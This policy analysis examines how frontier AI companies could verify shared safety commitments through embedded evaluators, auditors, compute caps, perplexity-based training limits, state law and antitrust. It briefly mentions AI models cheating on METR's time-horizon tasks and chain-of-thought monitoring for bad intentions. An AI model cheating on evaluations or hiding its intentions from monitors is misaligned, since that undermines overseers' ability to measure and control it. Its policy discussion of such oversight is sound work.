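METR takes no fee for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. Taking no fee removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR can't do the work without access, and Anthropic decides who gets access to its models. A company that dislikes a finding could presumably give the next evaluator less access or choose a different evaluator. A common body that assigned evaluators to companies would reduce this pressure.

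The evaluation team's small size is another limitation. In *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects a team that small to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and thinks the real test is whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models improve.

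Evaluators don't have to catch everything to deter a breach, though. Suppose a breach continues from round to round, and they have a probability q of catching it in each one. Keeping the agreement then pays when

δq(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R).

With the same payoffs as before, q, the chance of discovery in each round, has to be only about 4% for a company with a δ of 0.9, and about 22% for one with a δ of 0.6. Six evaluators might manage that. But this assumes that there is a new chance of discovery in every round. If the company knows which teams the evaluators never have time to visit, it can put the forbidden work there, and q falls to zero.

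### Auditors and what they can count

An external auditor has a narrower job than an embedded evaluator, who can follow up whatever looks dangerous. The auditor compares a company's conduct with a written standard and reports whether they match. The standard therefore has to exist before the audit can begin, yet the White House Accord's deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before its deadline for minimum standards. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told the Associated Press that auditing will remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies settle their measures and publish them.

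In his September essay, Pachocki wants a fuller system, in which today's company safety frameworks would become widely mandated safety bars for continued development. Third-party auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce these bars. Auditors would be most useful for bars that involve counting something.

Computing power is a good candidate for checking. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that developers regularly disclose how they use their chips and that an independent auditor verify the figures. Developers would then move computing power away from research on making models more capable. In their example, the share used for this research falls from 64% to 19%, and most of the difference goes to serving customers. They roughly estimate that capping the share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period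 of extremely rapid AI-driven progress) by a year.

An auditor can count chips fairly easily, but someone has to decide which work is capabilities research. A company near its cap would want to relabel an experiment as safety work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026), Westover and Sheffield offer a definition that is meant to still apply when companies rename or rearrange work to avoid it. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress, and they don't worry much about activities that use little computing power. The safest definition, they acknowledge, would count everything an AI company does, but it would leave the company no spare computing power for safety research.

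Anthropic's promises of 30 November show how hard it is to audit conduct without an agreed starting point. Anthropic said it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date. The blog's author still believes Anthropic moved something, because its stock market prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But an auditor arriving in January could only check Anthropic's account against the company's own calendar. If a developer lodged its training plans with an evaluator in advance, the evaluator could easily confirm a later delay.

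Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days after training it. Safety and security work is exempt, so the promise has the same definition problem as the compute cap.

### What the Forum's members tell each other

Companies can also inform each other directly, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists the six companies in the pilot: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

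The agreement limits how recipients may use information that others share. The permitted uses include detecting attacks, improving safeguards, testing models and planning for incidents. All of them concern the recipient's own safety work or safety research in general, and none is for checking whether another member has kept a promise. The Forum says it built legal and technical systems to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, and that the first year led to concrete safety improvements at member companies.

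The information-sharing agreement covers flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. It would not require a member to tell the others when it will start a training run, what its next model can do in ordinary commercial work, or whether it skipped a test. A company could therefore comply fully with it while breaking a separate agreement to delay a model.

The Forum itself calls information sharing "heavily trust-dependent", because companies stop contributing if they fear that a rival or regulator will use what they disclose against them. It therefore advises against schemes in which sharing information automatically triggers a duty to report to the authorities. This is sensible if the purpose is to fix flaws quickly, but an arrangement that works only when members don't expect to be punished for what they share can't do much to replace trust.

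xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek aren't in the pilot, and neither are Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines. The Forum says it is working to include other frontier companies. For a newcomer this would be a useful first joint arrangement, but its rivals would still need another way to check a promise about training or release.

### A common limit on training

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed a limit that every developer could measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues for comparing models by how well they predict a fixed body of data, and he published OpenAI's figures as a first step. The measure applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word, or a piece of a word or code).

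If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the test data contains N tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ.

Lower log-perplexity is better. A log-perplexity of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of e^0.76, or about 2.1, so the model's average uncertainty is about the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measured this on internal code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At around 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

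He wants developers to commit to common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. He had warned in his September essay that OpenAI could rely on chain-of-thought monitoring less and less. He named neither the first limit nor a starting date, as Rosario (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*.

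Two rivals responded with their own figures. Microsoft reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi). Anthropic followed on 4 December, publishing its pretraining curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but thought this one had drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

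One difficulty is that developers split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its log-perplexity. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a total log-probability of −700. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their log-perplexities are 0.70 and 0.56, so the second model has crossed a limit of 0.68 even though it predicts the passage no better.

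Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, suggested a fairly simple remedy for this, which is to measure bits per byte. This divides the total by the length of the original data instead of the number of tokens. For a 4,000-byte passage, both models score about 0.25. OpenAI employees also replied to Davidmanheim that Pachocki hadn't made a specific proposal and that the adjustment wasn't hard.

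Deliberate manipulation is harder to deal with. Developers normally want low perplexity, but under a limit they would want their models to look worse than they are. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a company could easily raise its perplexity while barely reducing the abilities it cares about. For example, it might exclude the kind of code in the test from its training data. Davidmanheim agrees that this would be easy on a known dataset, though he thinks most other measures are easier to game. An evaluator could help by choosing the test data in secret and running the test itself.

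The measure also misses everything that happens after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges this, according to Mint's *Explained*. Teaching a model to reason step by step makes it much more capable without lowering its perplexity. On OpenAI's chart, thezvi finds little difference between the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress between them. A change in how OpenAI divided text into tokens may partly explain why the scores are so close, but few people would say that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4.

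Testing finished models would account for the later training, but such tests can be very imprecise. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes in half its attempts. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. If developers had agreed on a limit of 40 hours, OpenAI and a rival could both have cited METR while disagreeing about whether the model exceeded it.

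Exceeding a time-horizon limit therefore couldn't safely trigger the end of an agreement, because a false alarm would return everyone to racing and companies could dispute the scoring each time. It could still trigger a less drastic response, such as a longer visit from evaluators or a pause of a few weeks while they examine the model. Developers would also have to agree on how to score cheating before anyone knew which company the rule would favor.

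A pretraining limit could constrain a company more tightly, but it would cover a narrower activity. The score improves gradually during a training run, so an evaluator could watch it approach the limit and the company could stop before crossing it. This comes close to the k = 0 case, in which a breach is stopped before it benefits the company. But the company could still improve its models through later training, and Stein-Perlman objects that it would keep accumulating better methods to use whenever the limit was lifted. He prefers caps on computing power. A developer might need to accept both, with a pretraining limit to control the next base model and a compute cap to slow related research.

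Even a well-measured limit binds only the companies that accept it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. It concludes that American companies would lose part of their lead under a compute cap, but probably not all of it. If so, they could keep such an agreement for a time and stay ahead of Chinese companies that hadn't joined.

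### What checking would cost a new company

Nobody has published what it would cost a start-up to host embedded evaluators. If the evaluator takes no fee, the direct cost is mostly desks, computers and free use of the models. Staff time probably costs more. Six evaluators would be more noticeable at a company with fifty employees than they are at Anthropic. A start-up would also worry more about leaks, because its value may depend on one research idea it hasn't yet turned into a product.

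Trained evaluators may be harder to find than money. A dozen developers with six evaluators each would need 72, and an evaluation organization with limited staff would have good reason to inspect the largest companies first. A newcomer willing to be inspected could then find nobody to do it. Narrow reviews like those at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels would take fewer people and might be enough for a company that trains one model a year.

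A perplexity test takes far fewer resources, since it only requires running a model over a fixed set of data. But Microsoft needed OpenAI's permission to use OpenAI's test set, and Suleyman called that access a special case. The two companies' scores were directly comparable only because Microsoft also used the same tokenizer. A new company without such a relationship would first have to ask a competitor for the test data, unless a neutral evaluator kept the data and ran the test for everyone.

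## The view that only governments can make shared terms hold

A developer can decline to host an evaluator such as METR, or host it for a year and then stop, and its rivals cannot take it to court. Supporters of legislation think every voluntary arrangement has this weakness, however good the checking is.

A developer that leaves a voluntary agreement loses only some reputation, even if it leaves right when it has a model worth releasing early. The White House Accord is vulnerable to such exits because the Trump administration hasn't said how it will monitor the companies, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

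A company that never signs can do even more damage. The more its competitors give up, the more it gains by staying out, and its gains push them to leave too. An article in Lawfare points out that every major frontier laboratory except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. If the shared terms were demanding, one exception could be enough to make the others leave. The Los Angeles Times op-ed *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026) predicts that the present calls for regulation will fail unless all the big companies take part.

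Even a unanimous agreement has to be reopened whenever a new developer catches up. Suppose two companies reach the frontier each year and each has an 80% chance of signing. The chance that all six newcomers have signed after three years is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%.

A law can apply to every company that trains a model above a certain size, so a company founded next year would be covered from the day it starts training its first such model. It wouldn't need a record of keeping promises, because its rivals would be relying on the state to enforce the law rather than on its word.

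### Who wants a law

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told NBC in September 2026 that "no one thinks self-regulation is enough", as NDTV's *'Self-regulation Is Not Enough'* reports. He wants Congress to require safeguards and monitoring because of the danger, which he says is no hoax. He doesn't oppose a "kill switch" that would let federal authorities halt a model, but thinks it would achieve too little without other safeguards.

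Nick Clegg, formerly Meta's president of global affairs, reaches a similar conclusion while rejecting the most serious warnings. He considers the idea of a robot that would "zap us all" nonsense (Lester, 2026, *AI warnings by tech leaders are 'apocalyptic hyperbole', says Sir Nick Clegg*), but he worries about a public revolt. At a conference in September, he pointed to cancelled data center projects and said the backlash would get worse without baseline standards of transparency, testing and accountability for everybody (Constantin, 2026, *Nick Clegg says AI labs can't keep marking their own homework*). He said these standards need not include testing before release. He also called the EU's AI Act a "dog's dinner" because lawmakers had drafted it before ChatGPT and then added to it in a hurry.

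In *Financial Crises Teach Us*, Graham Steele (2026) of the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, draws on the history of finance. He accepts that a self-regulatory organisation could be part of AI regulation but says it could never be all of it. He is concerned that rushed rules will lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors. In *Fear Itself*, written for the same institute, Wilkins (2026) calls for democratic oversight that involves workers and civil society.

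The best-known self-regulator in finance, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), polices American stockbrokers but depends on the state. It can draft its own rules, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, has to approve them, as the law professor Andrew Tuch explains in Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l'IA* (2026). A new brokerage generally has to join FINRA before it can deal with the public, whether or not the older firms trust it. The Lawfare article lists what the Frontier Model Forum lacks compared with FINRA: statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight. Le360 reports that even a watchdog created by the AI industry alone would need a law, partly to protect its members from accusations of collusion.

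The most detailed proposal comes from California. Random Lengths News reports that Governor Gavin Newsom presented recommendations on 18 November under which the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Four outside experts advised on the proposal: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Hadfield also co-wrote the 2019 paper with Askell and Brundage on trust between developers.

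Several of the proposals would correct weaknesses in companies' own arrangements. METR had to let Anthropic redact much of its best evidence. California's licensed auditors would give state regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing the Anadolu news agency. Evaluators also depend on the companies they evaluate. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The experts suggest that the state consider assigning evaluations itself, and that it be able to revoke the license of an auditor that isn't independent or competent enough.

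According to CalMatters, developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days, and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. The state could limit that use, and it could order a company to halt a model if officials had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. UA.News reports that the order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it, and that officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the danger.

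None of this is binding without new legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly once he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### How a law changes the payoffs

Let f be the penalty a company should expect if it breaks the shared terms, meaning the fine multiplied by the chance that the state imposes it. A company that breaks them alone now gets T − f instead of T. If both companies break them, each gets P − f instead of P. A company does better by complying, whatever its rival does, when

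f > T − R and f > P − S.

With R = 10, S = 0, T = 12 and P = 4, the companies start in a prisoner's dilemma. An expected penalty above 4 satisfies both conditions. A penalty between 2 and 4 only turns the dilemma into an assurance game, with this trust threshold:

p > (P − S − f) / (R − T + P − S) = (4 − f) / 2.

A law can also help a company that complies while its rival doesn't. If a regulator quickly orders the rival's model off the market, A gets back many of the customers it had lost. Suppose this raises S from 0 to 6.

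| Legal backing | R | S | T | P | When A does better by complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 12 | 4 | Never |
| Expected penalty of 3 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 | If it is more than 50% sure of B |
| Expected penalty of 5 | 10 | 0 | 7 | −1 | Always |
| Expected penalty of 3, and withdrawal of B's model | 10 | 6 | 9 | 1 | Always |

Withdrawal therefore reduces the penalty needed to deter early release. It would also lower T, because the company that released early would lose the customers it had taken, so the table probably understates withdrawal's effect.

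A law with a small penalty can leave the companies with roughly the same incentives as before. If one unit in the table is worth €100 million, A gains €200 million by breaking the terms while B complies. A fine of €20 million, even if A were certain to pay it, would leave the prisoner's dilemma intact.

### Whom the existing laws cover

The EU's AI Act has the broadest reach. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the developer must then assess and reduce that risk. This threshold applies regardless of the company's age or revenue, so a start-up that trains such a model and offers it in the EU has the same basic duties as Google. A company that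 trains one but never puts it on the market may fall outside the Act.

The maximum fine varies with company size because the Commission can impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, or six units in the table. If the company expects a 50% chance of the full fine, f is 3 and it complies if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will. For a start-up with no sales, the maximum is €15 million, or 0.15 units, far too little to outweigh a gain of €200 million. A fine of that size could still hurt a company short of cash, but the Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model is likely to matter more to a newcomer.

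California's current frontier AI law, SB 53, dates from September 2025. It gives companies and the public a way to report critical safety incidents, protects whistleblowers and lets the state attorney general seek civil penalties (Governor of California, 2025). Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The state can therefore enforce a company's own promises, though companies still choose most of what they promise.

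The revenue test exempts many young companies from these duties. Safe Superintelligence, which has released little, could train a model as large as Anthropic's and stay below the revenue threshold. It would still have to report critical incidents, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. A start-up whose revenue passed $500 million in March 2027 would not count as large until January 2028. The test does not exempt xAI, because the law counts its revenue together with SpaceX's.

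Exempting small companies from paperwork makes sense when their models are weak, and it helps them compete. But a model's danger depends on its capabilities, not its developer's revenue. If the law exempts a company at the frontier, it creates a holdout, and larger rivals would have the usual reason to resent complying alone. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for those rivals. Based on the figures in the table, the attorney general would need to prove a couple of hundred violations before the penalties matched the gain from breaking the terms.

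New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Illinois lawmakers have taken up a frontier AI bill, SB 315. Of California's two newest measures, Random Lengths News describes SB 813 as a framework for independent organizations that can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 as a state registry for AI auditors with standards for their independence. Neither sets a threshold for developers. Newsom's recommendations would add a requirement to use such auditors.

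It is still unsettled whether that obligation would apply to new companies. Random Lengths News reports baseline standards for "all AI companies", but UA.News refers to major developers of advanced models. California's legislators would have to define which companies are covered, and a revenue test like the one in SB 53 would leave out the companies that the others know least about.

Some law already applies to everyone. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, argues in *Slippery slop* that product liability, negligence and consumer protection law already cover AI companies. She also wants Congress to consider mandatory testing. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters. These laws have no revenue threshold, but they mostly apply after someone has been hurt. They also deter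 a start-up less than an established company, because a court can't collect more than the start-up owns.

### Can companies rely on the state?

A company deciding whether to comply has to predict what the government will do, and the American government has been hard to predict. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws (The Signal, *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse*, 2026).

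In June 2026 the Trump administration intervened. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. The government showed it could stop a model quickly, but competitors could not have known how long the restriction would last or whether they would face the same treatment. By September, Trump was writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as LBC's *The UK 'needs access' to US and Chinese AI models* reports.

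The payoff table can include this uncertainty. Suppose a company expects a penalty of 5 under one administration and none under the next, and thinks each is equally likely to be in office when a breach comes to light. Then f is 2.5, and the company complies only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will. If both administrations would impose the penalty of 5, the company would comply whatever it expected its rival to do. Doubts about enforcement therefore make companies need to trust each other again, which hurts newcomers most.

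The government also has little capacity to find breaches. Its testing center, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in November that the center gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A new director lost the job within days in April and the next one resigned after a few months, so the head of the center's parent institute is also serving as the center's acting director. The center has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that its staff now have instructions to report informally to a White House office.

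Some people think closer ties to the White House could bring the center more money and attention. Those ties could also make companies trust its findings less. A developer that believes a rival with better political connections will get a gentler assessment has less reason to expect that rival to face a penalty. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, so at least one of the companies it tests apparently wants it to be stronger.

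The federal task force on AI has so far promised to clarify existing obligations more than to create new ones. Emil Michael, its vice chair and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said on 4 November that it would set out all the laws and regulations that apply to American AI laboratories "in the next week or two", according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. A start-up could use such a list to see what it must already do, but the list would add no penalty or inspector. Michael presented the list partly as a way to avoid legislation that "could kill the industry".

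Critics conclude that someone other than the government should set the rules. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* argues that nobody in government can or should design the rules, so the industry has to. But the same article quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor, who says companies regulate themselves partly to stave off government intervention. The op-ed on nuclear power makes a similar point about finance, biotechnology and aviation, and expresses concern that the government has lost the ability to intervene credibly in AI. If it has, self-regulation has the same weakness as a law, because both rely at least partly on a credible threat of government action.

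Ramzanali and Lenhart would have Congress set up a new expert agency, because a statute is harder to undo than a president's decision. Rost (2026) offers some support for formal authority in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which compares six existing arrangements. He rated accountability as strong at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which can recall a medical device or withdraw its authorization, and considered the voluntary commitments of frontier laboratories the weakest institutional design of the six. However, the ratings are one person's judgment, and most of the AI devices the FDA has authorized are narrow systems that its reviewers can still understand.

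A national law also does not bind foreign competitors unless they want to sell in that country. NDTV reports that opponents of regulation, including Trump, say new restrictions would give China an advantage. In October, however, Jack Clark of Anthropic said that Trump opposed the idea of regulation but China did not, according to AFP's *Anthropic co-founder renews call for robust regulation of frontier AI*. American companies would have less to fear from complying if the United States and China imposed similar duties. If only one did, they would still have to consider what happens when they keep the terms and a rival doesn't.

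### Whether a law would come in time

Governments usually regulate a technology well after its harms appear. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) gives several examples. The SEC was created in 1934, five years after the stock market crashed. Doctors identified black lung, a disease of coal miners, in the mid-19th century, but federal oversight of coal dust began only in 1969.

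Supporters of California's plan think they have much less time than that. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin cites evidence that recursive self-improvement could be possible as early as the summer of 2027. On that view, limits must be in place within three to six months, or nine at most. He considers California the government most likely to meet that deadline, because a strong federal law would have to overcome a presidential veto, while California's governor and legislature broadly agree. The companies also couldn't move all their researchers out of the state within a few months.

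Wiblin thinks Congress is unlikely to override California soon and sees a court challenge as the bigger risk. If a judge suspended the law for a year, it would be useless on his timetable, even if the court never struck it down. During that year, developers would have only their voluntary agreements, and any company that expected the suspension would have little reason to prepare for the law.

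## The view that the leading companies should not write the terms

Some people would object to shared safety terms even if every company kept them from the first day, because they expect today's leading developers to write, or at least shape, the terms in ways that protect their own lead.

### Who objects, and to what

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Aidan Gomez, co-founder and chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to the leading companies writing the terms. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he agrees that AI needs guardrails and warns that cyberattacks are getting cheaper faster than defenses are improving. He sees the dispute as being about who drafts the rules, who can take part and whom the rules protect. He considers "cartel" the accurate term if a few dominant companies set both the safety standards and the speed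 of progress.

Gomez offers two precedents. In 1975 the SEC designated three firms whose bond ratings would count under its capital rules, but it never published criteria that a fourth firm could meet. He says there were still only three 25 years later, and that they then gave top ratings to subprime mortgage securities. His other example is a 1985 exemption from European competition law, which carmakers had lobbied for by arguing that cars were complex and safety-critical, so manufacturers should control who sold and serviced them.

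The experience with rating agencies is a good warning against a closed list of AI auditors, especially if developers pay the auditors. It is less relevant to safety terms in general, since much of the trouble came from agencies taking fees from the companies whose securities they rated. The European exemption at least had an expiry date, and the European Commission tightened the rules when it renewed them in 2002.

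Cohere also has a commercial interest in the argument. Boursorama's *IA : le patron de Cohere alerte sur la dépendance technologique de l'Europe* reports that it had about 700 employees in June and was selling itself in Europe and Asia as an alternative to dependence on American suppliers. In the same interview, Gomez called a pause stupid and unrealistic and said Canada and Europe should speed up. But he doesn't want companies to be free of common rules. He told a conference in Toronto that solutions would come from the public and government in consultation with industry, as Karadeglia and Lord (2026) report in *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*.

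Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, is suspicious of the regulations as well. He said at Georgetown University on 15 September that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. A law written by Congress might satisfy Gomez, but Ferguson could still see it as a barrier if the leading companies had lobbied for it.

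Supporters of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, worry about who will be allowed to do research. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, warns in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) that a few private companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who may do frontier research and which parts of the technology outsiders can see. He takes the danger of misuse seriously but thinks concentrated power is also a danger.

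Open-weight developers could also face terms they cannot meet, however much they spend. A company that runs its model on its own servers can withdraw it after an accident, but nobody can recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded. If the shared terms require every developer to be able to shut its model down, they rule out open-weight release. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain from this, since free models compete with theirs. The requirement could still be justified, because a dangerous model is harder to control when nobody can recall it.

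### Safety as each company's own duty

A separate argument is that developers don't need joint terms because each should make its own products safe. Jonathan Kanter, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, has said AI firms "do not need to coordinate" to deliver safe and secure products. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a law-firm analysis from October, quotes him.

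Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, accepted individual duties of this kind when he signed the White House Accord. AI Central, a newsletter critical of the accord, lists the accord's four layers: monitoring a model's capabilities, an internal verification team, an external auditor and a board committee. A company can do all four without making any agreement with a rival. Huang's signature therefore fits the position that safety is each company's own duty, and it doesn't commit Nvidia to any joint limit.

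This position avoids both the cartel problem and the question of who writes the terms. It works if a company would be careful anyway, or if customers and courts would punish carelessness, but not if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run suggests that a developer will sometimes slow down alone, at least for a few weeks. In July, however, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

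### Why the same rule costs a small company more

Many of the costs of following a safety rule are fixed. A company needs much the same secure facilities, incident reporting system and specialist lawyers whether it trains one model a year or ten. If F is the fixed cost, B the company's annual budget and v the share of the budget that goes on costs that grow with the company, such as computing power for tests, then

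share of budget spent on compliance = F / B + v.

Suppose F is $15 million and v is 1%. The budgets below are hypothetical.

| Company | Annual budget | Fixed cost | Other costs | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader | $10 billion | $15 million | $100 million | 1.15% |
| Mid-sized developer | $500 million | $15 million | $5 million | 4% |
| Start-up | $50 million | $15 million | $0.5 million | 31% |

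The leader pays by far the most in dollars, but the start-up spends almost a third of its budget. Delays also hurt the start-up more. If it has enough cash for 18 months, a two-month wait for an evaluation uses up a ninth of that time.

The leader might even profit from the rule. It pays $115 million a year, so it gains if the rule keeps out a competitor that would have cut its annual profits by more than that, whether or not the rule makes anyone safer. The leader's extra cost is even lower if it was already doing the required work, which AI Central says is the case for the frontier laboratories that signed the accord. The accord suggests that its measures may later "make sense to codify into laws and regulations", and AI Central concludes that the signatories have in effect drafted rules they already meet.

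That conclusion is premature. Hiring an auditor and setting up a board committee need not cost much, and smaller developers can't know how heavy the burden would be until they see the minimum standards for internal controls, which are due at the end of January 2027.

A start-up with $50 million probably couldn't train a frontier model anyway. If training one takes a budget of $1 billion, compliance costs 2.5% of it, which is unlikely to keep anyone out of the market. But Ferguson said in August that the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If $100 million became enough, complying with the same rule would take 16% of the budget, so the fixed cost would matter most just as new companies were becoming able to compete.

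Ferguson also described competition between model developers as "pretty ferocious", and his main concern then was monopoly in chips, energy and construction. A month later, he discussed what regulation and an exemption could do to a market he considered healthy.

### What competition law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, prohibits only agreements that restrain trade. A developer that decides on its own to slow down or host METR doesn't break it.

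If there is an agreement, a court must then decide how to judge it. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that the Supreme Court has long read the Act as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints. Courts condemn some agreements "per se", meaning without examining their effects. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up a market, rig bids or restrict output. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

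An antitrust case over a joint slowdown could depend on whether the court condemns the agreement outright or weighs its effects first. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat the slowdown as a restriction of output, and that a safety motive would then be unlikely to save it. The firm expects a court to be more lenient toward companies that invest together in safety research while each sets its own timetable. But courts usually condemn outright only the kinds of agreement they know well, and a pact to slow AI development for safety reasons would be new to them.

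Even under the rule of reason, preventing a disaster may not count in the companies' favor. A professional society of engineers barred its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defense in 1978, because the law is based on the assumption that competition is good and courts can't make an exception whenever an industry disagrees. Developers would therefore do better to argue that their agreement improves competition, perhaps because customers will buy more from companies whose models have passed a common test.

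The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some joint projects partial protection from antitrust law. A court must judge a qualifying research venture under the rule of reason, and if the companies notify the government in time, a private plaintiff who wins gets only actual damages instead of the usual triple amount. The Act would suit a joint laboratory for studying deception in AI models, but it would be little use for a slowdown, because it generally excludes agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture.

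### Which terms carry the most legal risk

In a 2014 statement, the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's analysis describes the statement as a useful model for sharing information about flaws in AI systems, but not for coordinating release dates or the pace of development. The ranking below is based on that distinction and on Holland & Knight's account of the law, though the order of the middle rows is a matter of judgment.

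| Possible term | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Telling each other about flaws, attacks and incidents | Low | It resembles the sharing that the agencies accepted in 2014 |
| Doing safety research together | Low to moderate | The cooperative research act may apply, but discussions could spread to product plans |
| Writing common tests and technical standards | Moderate | The standards could shut out a competitor that had no part in writing them |
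| Setting common conditions for release or further training | High | They affect what each company sells and when |
| Capping computing power or slowing development together | Highest | A court could treat it as a restriction of output |

The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement belongs in the first row. Pachocki's common limits on training and Larsen and Dean's proposed compute cap belong in the last. This complicates the plan to build trust by starting small, because the law permits the first steps but becomes an obstacle as the stakes rise.

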